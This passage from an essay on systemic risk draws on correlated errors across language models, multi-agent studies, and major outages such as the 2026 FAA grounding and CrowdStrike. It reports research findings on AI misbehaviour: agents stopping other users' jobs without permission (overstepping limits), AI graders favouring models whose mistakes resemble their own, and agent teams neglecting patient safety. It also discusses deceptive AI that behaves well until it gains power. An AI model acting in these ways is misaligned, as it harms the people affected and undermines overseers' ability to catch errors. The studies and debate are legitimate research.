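Another common fear is that an applicant whom the shared algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, although monoculture changes which people they are. This reply works because the number of jobs is fixed. It does not apply to a program that overlooks tumours on scans. Missing one patient's tumour does not help the program find another's, so if every hospital uses it, the missed tumours add up across all of them.

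### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

The beta-factor model suggests that anyone who relies on an AI model should have another company's model check its answers. The check is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two large language models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Their paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford and one by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

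| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Helm) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Using different suppliers made little difference. After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often than models from different companies on the Stanford leaderboard, and about seven points more often on the other. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common.

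Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real CVs, in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got no interviews. Some of these unanimous rejections may have been correct, since some applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job.

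Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a measure of agreement that subtracts the amount expected from accuracy alone. They sorted the models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In another test, nine models graded other models' answers, and each gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

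The rates in the table cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of β, which is the share of one model's errors that the other also makes because of a shared cause. They are closer to a measure of whether anyone would notice the errors. When both models are wrong, a user who compares their answers will know that at least one is mistaken if they differ, but matching answers will seem to confirm the error.

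Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because even unrelated models would choose the same tempting wrong answer on some questions. Tieman and Markou (2026) account for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using other models' answers to estimate how often errors coincide on each question. They studied 38 models on ten benchmarks and tried to predict which pairs would fail together by compressing the two models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. Texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together.

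Pairs of models whose texts had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the link was modest, with an average correlation of about −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. When groups of five models voted, those chosen for this kind of difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The reduction would be far larger if the models' errors were independent.

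In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 80% of the time would produce a correct majority on more than 99% of questions.

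These rates all come from tests with short, fixed answers and may not hold for longer work. Similar output also does not always indicate a shared flaw. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined code submitted to data science contests between 2019 and mid-2026. The code's literal wording had become more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that the approaches behind it had converged.

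### Acting in step

Financial institutions can harm one another just by doing the same thing at the same time. Suppose ten funds each hold £10 million of the same bond, and buyers can take £20 million a day without a large fall in price. If the funds measure risk in different ways, bad news might lead two to sell today and two more tomorrow, which buyers can absorb. If all ten use the same risk model, they try to sell £100 million at once, and the price collapses. This common-mode failure starts a cascade when the lower price makes the bond look riskier to other investors, who sell too.

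Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, argue that AI makes institutions more likely to fail together. Automation favours the best standard methods, so institutions adopt the same ones and change their behaviour at the same time. They distinguish *exogenous* risk, which comes from outside the financial system, such as an asteroid hitting the City of London, from *endogenous* risk, which people in the system create through their interactions. Nearly all risk models treat risk as exogenous. This assumption does little harm while each institution is small and acts independently, but it fails when many of them react together.

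Past crises are of limited help. According to Daníelsson and colleagues, a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a financial crisis once every 43 years. They think a machine trained on all the financial data from 1990 to 2007 would have learned nothing about the 2008 crisis. People learn from each crisis and tend not to repeat exactly the same mistakes, but the details of the next one are usually new.

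Part of their case is out of date, notably the claim that AI cannot reason about events it has not seen. The argument about lockstep does not depend on that claim, because very capable systems can also reach the same conclusion at the same moment. This can be a problem even when the conclusion is correct.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated computer servers. Nine AI agents each had one job to run and one chance left before the deadline. The larger server could take six jobs and the smaller one two, so eight of the nine jobs could have finished. Every agent received a true report that the larger server was working again.

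With four of the five AI models tested, nearly all the agents chose the larger server. About six jobs finished, and the smaller server was almost entirely idle. The agents made the same choice because they had the same information and responded to it in the same way. They could not have copied one another, because they could not see one another's choices.

Giving the agents different information helped. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. When all nine agents had different numbers, those running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 6.00 when they had no number. When all nine had the same number, the average fell to 5.12 because whole groups responded to it in the same way. Different numbers also helped Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing the larger server.

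The experiment isolates the mechanism, but it used servers with fixed capacity, not markets. A regulator cannot use it to estimate how alike real banks' trading systems are, or how much they would sell in a crisis.

### Teams of agents

Nine agents working on a task have more chances to spot a mistake than one agent does. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the result safer. They compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers.

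In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents had to build a news recommender that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, at three points. A safety test on a single agent is therefore a poor guide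 to how a team will behave, and a team that does well on one task may do badly on another.

Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part. They were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it if they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of human bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help.

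Group chats and mutual review did not reliably fix the problem. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. The study had no mixed teams for comparison, and groups of quite different people also fail in this way, so it does not show that using copies of one model caused the problem.

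In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but draw on the same resource. They compared teams of these agents with a single coordinating agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. Agents running some other models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission.

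The causes and remedies differed between settings. Agents booking urgent appointments at a full clinic often offered patients a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Agents often placed group orders before reading one another's messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with about 46% when rerun without the block. Putting one agent in charge helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to these orders.

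Both research teams successfully learned from failures after they happened. They could do this because no real patients were involved and they could run a scenario twenty times or more. Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may not be a team lead or common guidance when agents of unconnected users interact. There is little evidence from outside the laboratory, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes research on these risks as only beginning.

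### One repair for everyone

A shared component can make a failure more widespread, but it also lets everyone who uses it apply the same repair. The FAA benefited from this after the grounding of November 2026, when it made the same change to dozens of similar routers. If each router had had a different design, engineers would have learned much less from a fault in one about the others.

Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring. If all firms use one algorithm, people can trace discrimination to its rankings and may find it easier to remove. If the firms use many algorithms, the outcome depends on how these interact and on which firm hires first. The argument is plausible, but they support it with models, not a measured case. They also suggest combining several algorithms into one shared algorithm, which would keep some of the benefit of variety, though they are unsure whether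 this is practical. Voting among language models has given poor results, which suggests that combining algorithms would add little where they make the same mistakes.

Sharing a component can also reveal rare faults sooner. Suppose a fault in a record system shows up once every 50 years at any one hospital. If 300 hospitals use the same system, the fault shows up somewhere about six times a year, and the first incident allows the supplier to repair all 300. If each hospital had a different system with its own rare fault, each would have to wait for its own failure, and each repair would help only one hospital.

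When many hospitals run the same software, how much they can learn from one another's failures depends on what triggers the fault. An unusual patient record triggers it at one hospital at a time, which gives the others a warning, but a particular date or a shared overnight update triggers it everywhere at once. Monoculture therefore helps people learn from faults with local triggers but leaves them most exposed to faults with a common trigger. The system that delivers repairs can be a common trigger, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world.

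Failures in language models may be both widespread and slow to repair. A company can correct its own model for all its customers, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also make the same mistakes. Users of different companies' models can therefore fail together, and each company has to find and correct the flaw separately.

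## What large outages have shown

The failure that grounded US flights on 13 November 2026 involved both a cascade and a shared component. A newly installed device at one small airport flooded a national network with messages, which overwhelmed ageing routers (the machines that direct data through a network) across the country.

### The grounding of November 2026

L3Harris, a contractor, owns and runs the network that carries the FAA's radio and radar data, and is replacing its copper wires with optical fibre. At many sites, this means installing a device that lets old equipment communicate with newer digital systems. The device comes from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

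The FAA had tested a sample of these devices and they passed, according to a letter from 13 senators described in *FAA router rollout paused as senators press for safety testing* (Silverman, 2026). L3Harris had also brought 68 of them into service without trouble. This was limited evidence of reliability, because even if one installation in a hundred failed on average, the chance that all 68 would work was about 50%. At that rate, the 3,648 conversions L3Harris planned would produce about 36 failures.

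Technicians first tried to install the device in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and failed. When a technician tried again on 13 November, the device had trouble configuring itself because the main fibre line had a fault he did not know about, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House committee on 1 December (Great Bend Post, *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop*, 2026). Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line.

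The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The network was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The FAA's early findings indicated that a router installed a few weeks earlier in Amarillo, Texas, had also malfunctioned.

These attempts overwhelmed 25-year-old routers throughout the network, according to MPR News' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026). Another manufacturer, Cisco, made the old routers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the new ones he had installed kept working (Burke, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, 2026). If so, the flood probably spread so far because many sites still relied on the same old equipment.

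Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude air traffic. The network never shut down completely, and controllers could still use parts of it to track and talk to aircraft. But the problems at times affected both the main and backup lines, because both relied on the same network.

The FAA then stopped departures nationwide as a precaution. This made the disruption wider than the fault, which had not reached five of the centres. It also made the situation safer, because an aircraft still at the gate does not need a controller to keep it away from others. The agency accepted a delay that airlines could recover from to reduce the risk of a collision.

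L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking both sites, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to Lars Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Newsweek, 2026). The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026). The FAA cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of the cancellations.

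### The dispute over the cause

Nearly three weeks later, the organisations involved still disagreed about what had gone wrong. In a statement of 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. The company said it had asked the router manufacturer, which it did not name, for new software.

HPE denied being the company in question, saying that its device was not a router and had "performed exactly as it was configured" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Cisco did not comment.

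Bedford told the House committee that a bad installation had exposed a flaw in the network's design. He said nobody had noticed the flaw until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". This sounds like one of Perrow's system accidents, but part of the failure was more ordinary. The first installation attempt had failed, and the technician continued with the second even though the device was not configuring properly. A supervisor might have stopped the work then without knowing about the flaw.

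Duffy put more of the blame on L3Harris when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December. He said that the equipment was not defective and that the disruption came from how L3Harris had configured it and where it sat in the network (Ryan, *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). He added that the technicians in Arkansas lacked adequate equipment to monitor for problems (ABC News, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*, 2026).

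Duffy admitted that the FAA had not supervised its contractor closely enough. He also said that L3Harris had not handed over its logs from the outage, a claim the company disputes. Soon after the hearing, his department asked its inspector general to investigate the company's testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

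These accounts are partly compatible, since a faulty line, wrong settings and old routers may all have been necessary for the flood. But they imply different repairs, new software in L3Harris's account and closer supervision in Duffy's. The Trump administration also used the outage to argue for replacing the old network, and asked Congress for another $50.1 billion, only about $10 billion of which would go towards updating the air traffic control system itself.

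The people who know most about the failure also have reasons not to be frank. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told the Associated Press that he expected a lawsuit and that "it's in nobody's interest to say what really happened".

Before the argument was settled, the FAA was able to disable the suspect function on similar routers, pause further installations, and begin searching the network for other design flaws. L3Harris promised to invest in better monitoring. For now, the network depends on the old Cisco routers that the flood overwhelmed.

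Duffy told the senators, "This particular incident will not happen again." He may well be right, since the FAA now knows about this combination of faults, but an outage 17 years earlier gives less reason to be confident that similar incidents won't happen.

### The outage of November 2009

On 19 November 2009, technicians from Harris replaced a router in Salt Lake City during planned maintenance. The new router's settings contained an error that blocked three-quarters of the routes for data, according to eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* (2009). The router failed to switch to a backup and shut down a second hub in Georgia. Pilots had to send their flight plans by email or fax, and the outage delayed 820 flights.

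Staff noticed the problem within minutes but needed almost four hours to find and remove the cause. Alarms meant to warn of overloaded processors did not alert anyone. Other maintenance work in Virginia complicated the search, and the routers that engineers sampled looked normal. Engineers repeatedly reset the faulty router, and data flowed between resets, until a technician removed a router card.

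Each outage began when the contractor replaced a router during routine work. The backups did not prevent either disruption, and each took hours to contain. Harris said in 2009 that it was working with the FAA to prevent similar outages. After the 2026 outage, senators again asked for proof that backups would take over and that technicians could undo a bad installation.

This counts against the claim that such failures can be learned from, but two outages are too few to establish a trend. L3Harris has moved thousands of sites and connections from copper to fibre, and says it did so largely without interruption. It may have learned a lot from the 2009 outage and still missed a different fault. The later outage did far more harm, but this does not prove that the network had become more fragile, because the 2009 outage mainly stopped the filing of flight plans, while the later one affected radio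 and radar.

### A market crash, a faulty update and a cloud outage

Other industries have had failures that spread just as quickly. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

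Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. They found that a large investor had used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

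The fall spread from futures to individual shares as many traders withdrew. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from what the shares had been worth moments before, some at a penny. The fall in futures stopped after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme share trades.

Regulators took nearly five months to publish their full explanation of the 2010 flash crash, and it was incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the next year.

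Within weeks of the crash, exchanges began halting trading in any major share whose price moved too far too fast. A later version of the rule caused problems on 24 August 2015, when it triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 began with an update to the data that the company's security software uses to recognise attacks. CrowdStrike explained the fault in an analysis published 18 days later. The update relied on 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because none needed the 21st. When the software tried to read it, Windows crashed.

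CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty software update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had disabled 8.5 million computers by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The computers crashed whenever they started, which could prevent them from downloading a repair, so staff had to fix many by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

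Afterwards CrowdStrike added the missing check and started to release such updates in stages. The industry could have learned this lesson in April 2010, when an update made antivirus software from McAfee, another security company, identify an essential Windows file as a virus. This disabled computers around the world. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer at the time, later co-founded CrowdStrike and was running it in 2024.

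Amazon's cloud outage of 20 October 2025 started in the system that updates the network addresses of a widely used database. According to the post-mortem Amazon published a few days later, the company ran several copies of an automated program so that one could take over if another failed. One copy fell behind and installed an outdated list of addresses just as another was deleting outdated lists. This left the database with no address, and the programs could not correct the error themselves.

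Engineers restored the database in less than three hours, but one of the Amazon services that depended on it, the system that starts new virtual servers, took about 14 hours from the start of the outage to recover fully. That system had lost track of many of its machines, and it tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts timed out. Amazon switched off the faulty automation worldwide while it prepared a repair.

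The same group of data centres, in Virginia, had suffered a large outage in December 2021. Amazon attributed it to an automated attempt to add capacity, which set off a surge of connections that overwhelmed its network equipment. The two outages had different triggers, but in both, many machines tried to connect at once, which made recovery harder. The FAA's network had a similar problem in 2026.

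Perrow's warning about safety devices also fits several of these cases. CrowdStrike's product exists to protect computers, Amazon had duplicated its program for resilience, and the flood in Arkansas began on a backup line.

### The cluster of November 2026

The FAA's failure was one of several within a week. Email and other Microsoft services failed around the world on 11 November. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had outages on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had them on 17 November. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives a separate explanation for most of them. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

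The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, and Bedford said investigators had found no sign that AI was involved in the FAA's outage.

AI may have played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations hurried to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not "come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since maintenance often includes patching.

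AI could plausibly make failures more widespread without malfunctioning, by finding flaws in software that many organisations use. Delaying a patch leaves an organisation open to attack, but installing it at once leaves less time to test it. When AI finds a flaw in something as common as PHP, a great many organisations face that choice in the same week, and a bad patch could disable many of them together. So far, the evidence consists of Clayton's explanation and some limited outages and delays that Grantham-Philips and colleagues attribute to the PHP repairs.

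Whether seven outages in seven days are too many for coincidence depends on how common such outages normally are. If 100 of them happened independently each year, a calendar week with seven or more would occur about once in five years. If there were only 50 a year, it would occur about once in 300 years. Nobody has a reliable count, and any count depends on which problems are included. The trouble at Marriott affected sign-ins on its website and app, and problems that small may happen far more than 100 times a year.

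Outages may also get more attention after a big failure. The security journalist Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, says he does not know whether there are more outages than usual. He points out that a Microsoft outage in September lasted longer than the one in November but received much less mainstream coverage. He argues that people are on edge after a large outage, so a minor one can quickly become news. He blames the failures on decades of neglect of old systems, which would be a reason to expect more outages even if the recent cluster was a coincidence.

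### Are failures getting wider?

These cases support the mechanisms behind the claim that failures are getting wider. In each of the large ones, a fault in one place or one product harmed people who had no direct dealings with its source. But the cases cannot show such a trend, because they were chosen only for their size.

No public record seems to measure the scope of outages consistently over many years. The available figures count different things, such as cancelled flights, crashed computers and mispriced trades. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data centre operators, found that the share reporting an outage in the previous three years fell from 78% in 2020 to 53% in 2024. This suggests that outages at individual sites have become rarer. The survey figures don't measure how many people each outage affects, so they don't contradict the scope claim, which allows for failures that are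 both rarer and wider.

Wide failures are not new. In January 1990, a software flaw disabled much of AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States for nine hours, and about half of all calls on the network failed. When a switch recovered from a fault, its messages could crash neighbouring switches, which ran the same software and could crash others as they recovered. The mechanism resembles the one discussed in hearings on the FAA's outage 36 years later. More activities probably stop now when a network does, but that is a judgement about dependence, not a measured trend in outages.

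### How well people learned

The evidence on whether people can learn from these failures afterwards is mixed. People contained all of them and restored what had stopped, usually within hours, but sometimes took much longer to explain them.

| Failure | Time to contain it | Time to a detailed official account |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, 2009 | About 4 hours | 4 days, for a timeline |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About half an hour | Nearly 5 months |
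| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, much longer to repair computers | 18 days |
| Amazon, 2025 | About 14 hours | A few days |
| FAA, 2026 | Nearly 5 hours | Cause still in dispute after 19 days |

CrowdStrike and Amazon could explain their failures fairly quickly because each controlled the part that had failed and held the records. In the Flash Crash and the grounding of 2026, investigators needed information from several organisations, some of which had reason to blame one another. Interdependence can therefore slow learning as well as spread failure. However, a company that investigates itself decides what to publish, so a fast account may be incomplete.

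The cases support Robin Hanson's premise that people cannot know the important details in advance. The FAA's tests did not reveal the flaw in its network, and CrowdStrike's checks did not catch that its software supplied 20 inputs where 21 were expected. The cases give less support to his premise that problems start small. Bedford said that the FAA's network "breaks every day" somewhere, yet those small failures had not revealed the flaw that stopped the country's flights. CrowdStrike's customers had no smaller version of their problem beforehand, because the earlier updates worked and the faulty one went to everyone at once.

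People also tended to learn the narrow lesson first. They repaired the particular fault, and years later a related one caused another outage at the same organisation or at a competitor. But the harm was bearable each time, and people had a second chance to learn. Every case passed Wildavsky and Weiner's test of whether people can recover.

That success is weak evidence about failures from which people could not recover, because a list of outages that engineers later studied and repaired was unlikely to include any. It is also weak evidence about failures of AI. Conventional software or equipment was at fault in the four largest cases since 2010, and AI's only reported role in the cluster was to find flaws that people then hurried to fix. Engineers could stop these failures by blocking two sites, withdrawing a file or switching off a program, and the source of the failure did not restart after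 they found and stopped it.

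## The case for learning after the fact

Defenders of learning after the fact can accept that the lessons people drew from these outages were often too narrow. They need only show that trying to foresee and prevent failures usually works worse, so their case begins with the drawbacks of prevention.

### What prevention costs

Wildavsky used "trial without error" to describe the demand that anything new be guaranteed harmless before anyone tries it. In his letter after Three Mile Island, he argued that the steam engine would never have met this demand. Its supporters would have had to rule out one imagined harm after another, and critics could always imagine more.

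He also thought the demand would make people less safe. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people find the faults in earlier ones. *Searching for Safety* (1988) adds that people who avoid new things keep the dangers they already have. A town that bans electric light until somebody proves it safe will still have fires from candles and oil lamps.

Prevention also competes with recovery for money. Suppose a town has £10 million and can think of 100 disasters, each costing £100,000 to prevent. If it prevents them all, it has nothing left for a disaster nobody thought of. If it prevents only the ten it fears most, it keeps £9 million for fire crews, hospital beds and repairs, which help in almost any emergency. Wildavsky favoured the second course.

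His argument is weaker when prevention is cheap and recovery is expensive. A £100,000 wall that would prevent a flood causing £5 million of damage is worth building if the chance of the flood is above one in fifty.

Wildavsky also argued that too much anticipation can make failures more widespread. Guarding against every conceivable risk raises costs until small organisations can no longer compete. A few large ones take over, and when something unexpected happens, they all respond the same way. Precaution can therefore create a monoculture. Wildavsky gave no measurements, and the effect must depend on the rule. An expensive certificate that only two suppliers can afford would have this effect, but a rule that hospitals keep paper copies of their records probably would not.

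In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends precaution by arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For example, a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a million people has the same expected number of deaths as a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing ten.

Wildavsky objected to adding extra caution for severe dangers. He wrote that weighing each danger by its probability and severity already accounts for how bad it would be, so adding caution afterwards counts the severity twice. This objection doesn't apply to Price's principle, which requires only the initial weighing.

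Hanson instead disputes how much would be lost by slowing AI progress. In *AI Risk Again*, he says that a tiny risk could justify large cuts in progress only if the same progress would still arrive later. He fears that it might never arrive, and gives the example of nuclear power, where he thinks rules inspired by nightmare scenarios have kept most of the technology's potential from being realized for seventy years.

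Hanson (2026), in *This Time Is Always Different*, generalises from such cases. He says opponents of big changes have often blocked them in some large region, and that on average this has gone badly for the region. He concedes that each change probably carried some risk of huge losses. This record is a reason for caution about bans, but it comes from a world in which none of those losses was final.

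### Wildavsky's own limits

Wildavsky warned that relying on resilience alone would overload society's capacity to respond. In *Searching for Safety*, he recommended anticipation mainly for dangers that people can predict with confidence and know how to prevent. Measles is such a danger, because doctors have a vaccine for it and know it will return. For a virus that nobody has seen yet, spare hospital beds are a better investment.

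He also supported one precaution that does not depend on predicting any particular accident. He wanted the country to use several sources of energy, so that trouble with one would leave the others working. If nuclear power had seemed likely to dominate the industry, he would have wanted to limit it. By the same reasoning, a government might limit how many hospitals use one record system before that system has caused any problems.

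Wildavsky goes further in his essay with Weiner, accepting that anticipation is necessary where a slight error could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The two describe two mistakes people can make in such a world, without saying which is worse. People can err by omission and let an avoidable disaster overwhelm them, or err by exhaustion and spend everything on disasters that never happen.

This case was hypothetical when they wrote. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled paired networks that are about that fragile near their threshold, though the model does not show whether people could recover.

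### What people can know in advance

Hanson argues for waiting mainly because people will know more later. He asked AI Impacts to imagine telling people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have done nothing useful, and training experts to try would have been absurd. He thinks building up a field of research makes sense only when the time it takes roughly matches the time until people need it.

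A more recent case shows how much can depend on details. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that Epic, a hospital software company, built to predict sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on doctors' own suspicions.

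Nobody could have predicted that particular mistake before the tool existed. People therefore need a concrete system to study, but they do not always have to put it into use first. A test on other hospitals' past records could have revealed the poor results before any doctor relied on the tool.

People can also make some preparations without knowing the details of a disaster. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Such an estimate can help people decide how much money and spare capacity to hold in reserve, though it does not prevent an attack or reveal how one would happen.

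There are now many concrete AI systems to study. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that it is being adopted faster than people can guard against the risks. These systems are the ones that matter for failures that spread through infrastructure, though Hanson could reply that they are not the ones people fear most. For these systems, the argument about missing details is now much weaker.

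### How long there is to wait

Hanson's other reason for waiting, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, is that money invested today will pay for far more analysis later. At 5% a year after inflation, £1 million grows to about £130 million in a century, which makes saving clearly attractive if the wait is that long. In five years it grows to only about £1.3 million, so saving makes sense only if the extra £300,000 is worth more than a five-year head start.

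The argument therefore depends on timing. In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He also worried that early warnings would backfire, because the public would have learned to dismiss them by the time the problem became urgent.

In 2023, he still expected the change to come within the next few centuries. Once it began, he thought it would take about a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems.

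But a decade of such rapid change may allow fewer rounds of learning than a decade does now. Regulators needed nearly five months to explain the Flash Crash. In an economy that doubles every three months, activity would more than triple while they worked, and the system they were explaining might no longer exist. Investigators with AI tools could work faster too, so the number of rounds depends on whether inquiries speed up as much as everything else.

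It is unclear whether Hanson has since changed his mind about timing. In *This Time Is Always Different*, he writes that AIs are humanity's descendants and are already inheriting its cultural values. A reader took this to mean he no longer thought advanced AI was decades or centuries away, but Hanson replied that he had said nothing about timescales. Most of his posts from September and October 2026 are about culture and morality.

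His recent arguments against a pause in AI development do not depend on AI being far off. He says people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. He also thinks a committee with the power to stop the work everywhere would be frightening, and would probably block the work indefinitely. The argument about saving money, however, mostly fails if AI is close.

### Do failures start small?

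Hanson claims that most things go wrong often and on a small scale. This is easiest to accept for systems whose results people can see, such as his example of an AI that schedules taxis. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why this might hold more generally. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, which breaks traffic laws or steals to do it. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. They argue that organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less, so the early failures happen where little is at stake.

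This works if a system behaves in important jobs as it did in minor ones. CrowdStrike's software had handled earlier updates without trouble because none of them used the faulty part. An AI system might also behave well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Hanson and his critics also disagree about whether AI progress will come in large jumps, which could skip the stage of small failures.

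Hanson wrote in 2023 that most computer systems are very well tested. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that this is true of only a few fields, such as chip design, medicine and aerospace, and that software fails constantly even there. Its example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the developers evidently had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a handful of turns. The case counts against Hanson's claim about testing but supports his view that failures start small, because this one did little damage.

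### Do those responsible pay?

The remaining premise is that the people who make and use a system suffer most of the harm when it fails. In Quillette, Hanson says the worst failures of control would resemble military coups, or managers who steal from a firm's owners. These harm the organisation but seldom threaten the rest of the world. He would extend liability where outsiders could suffer more.

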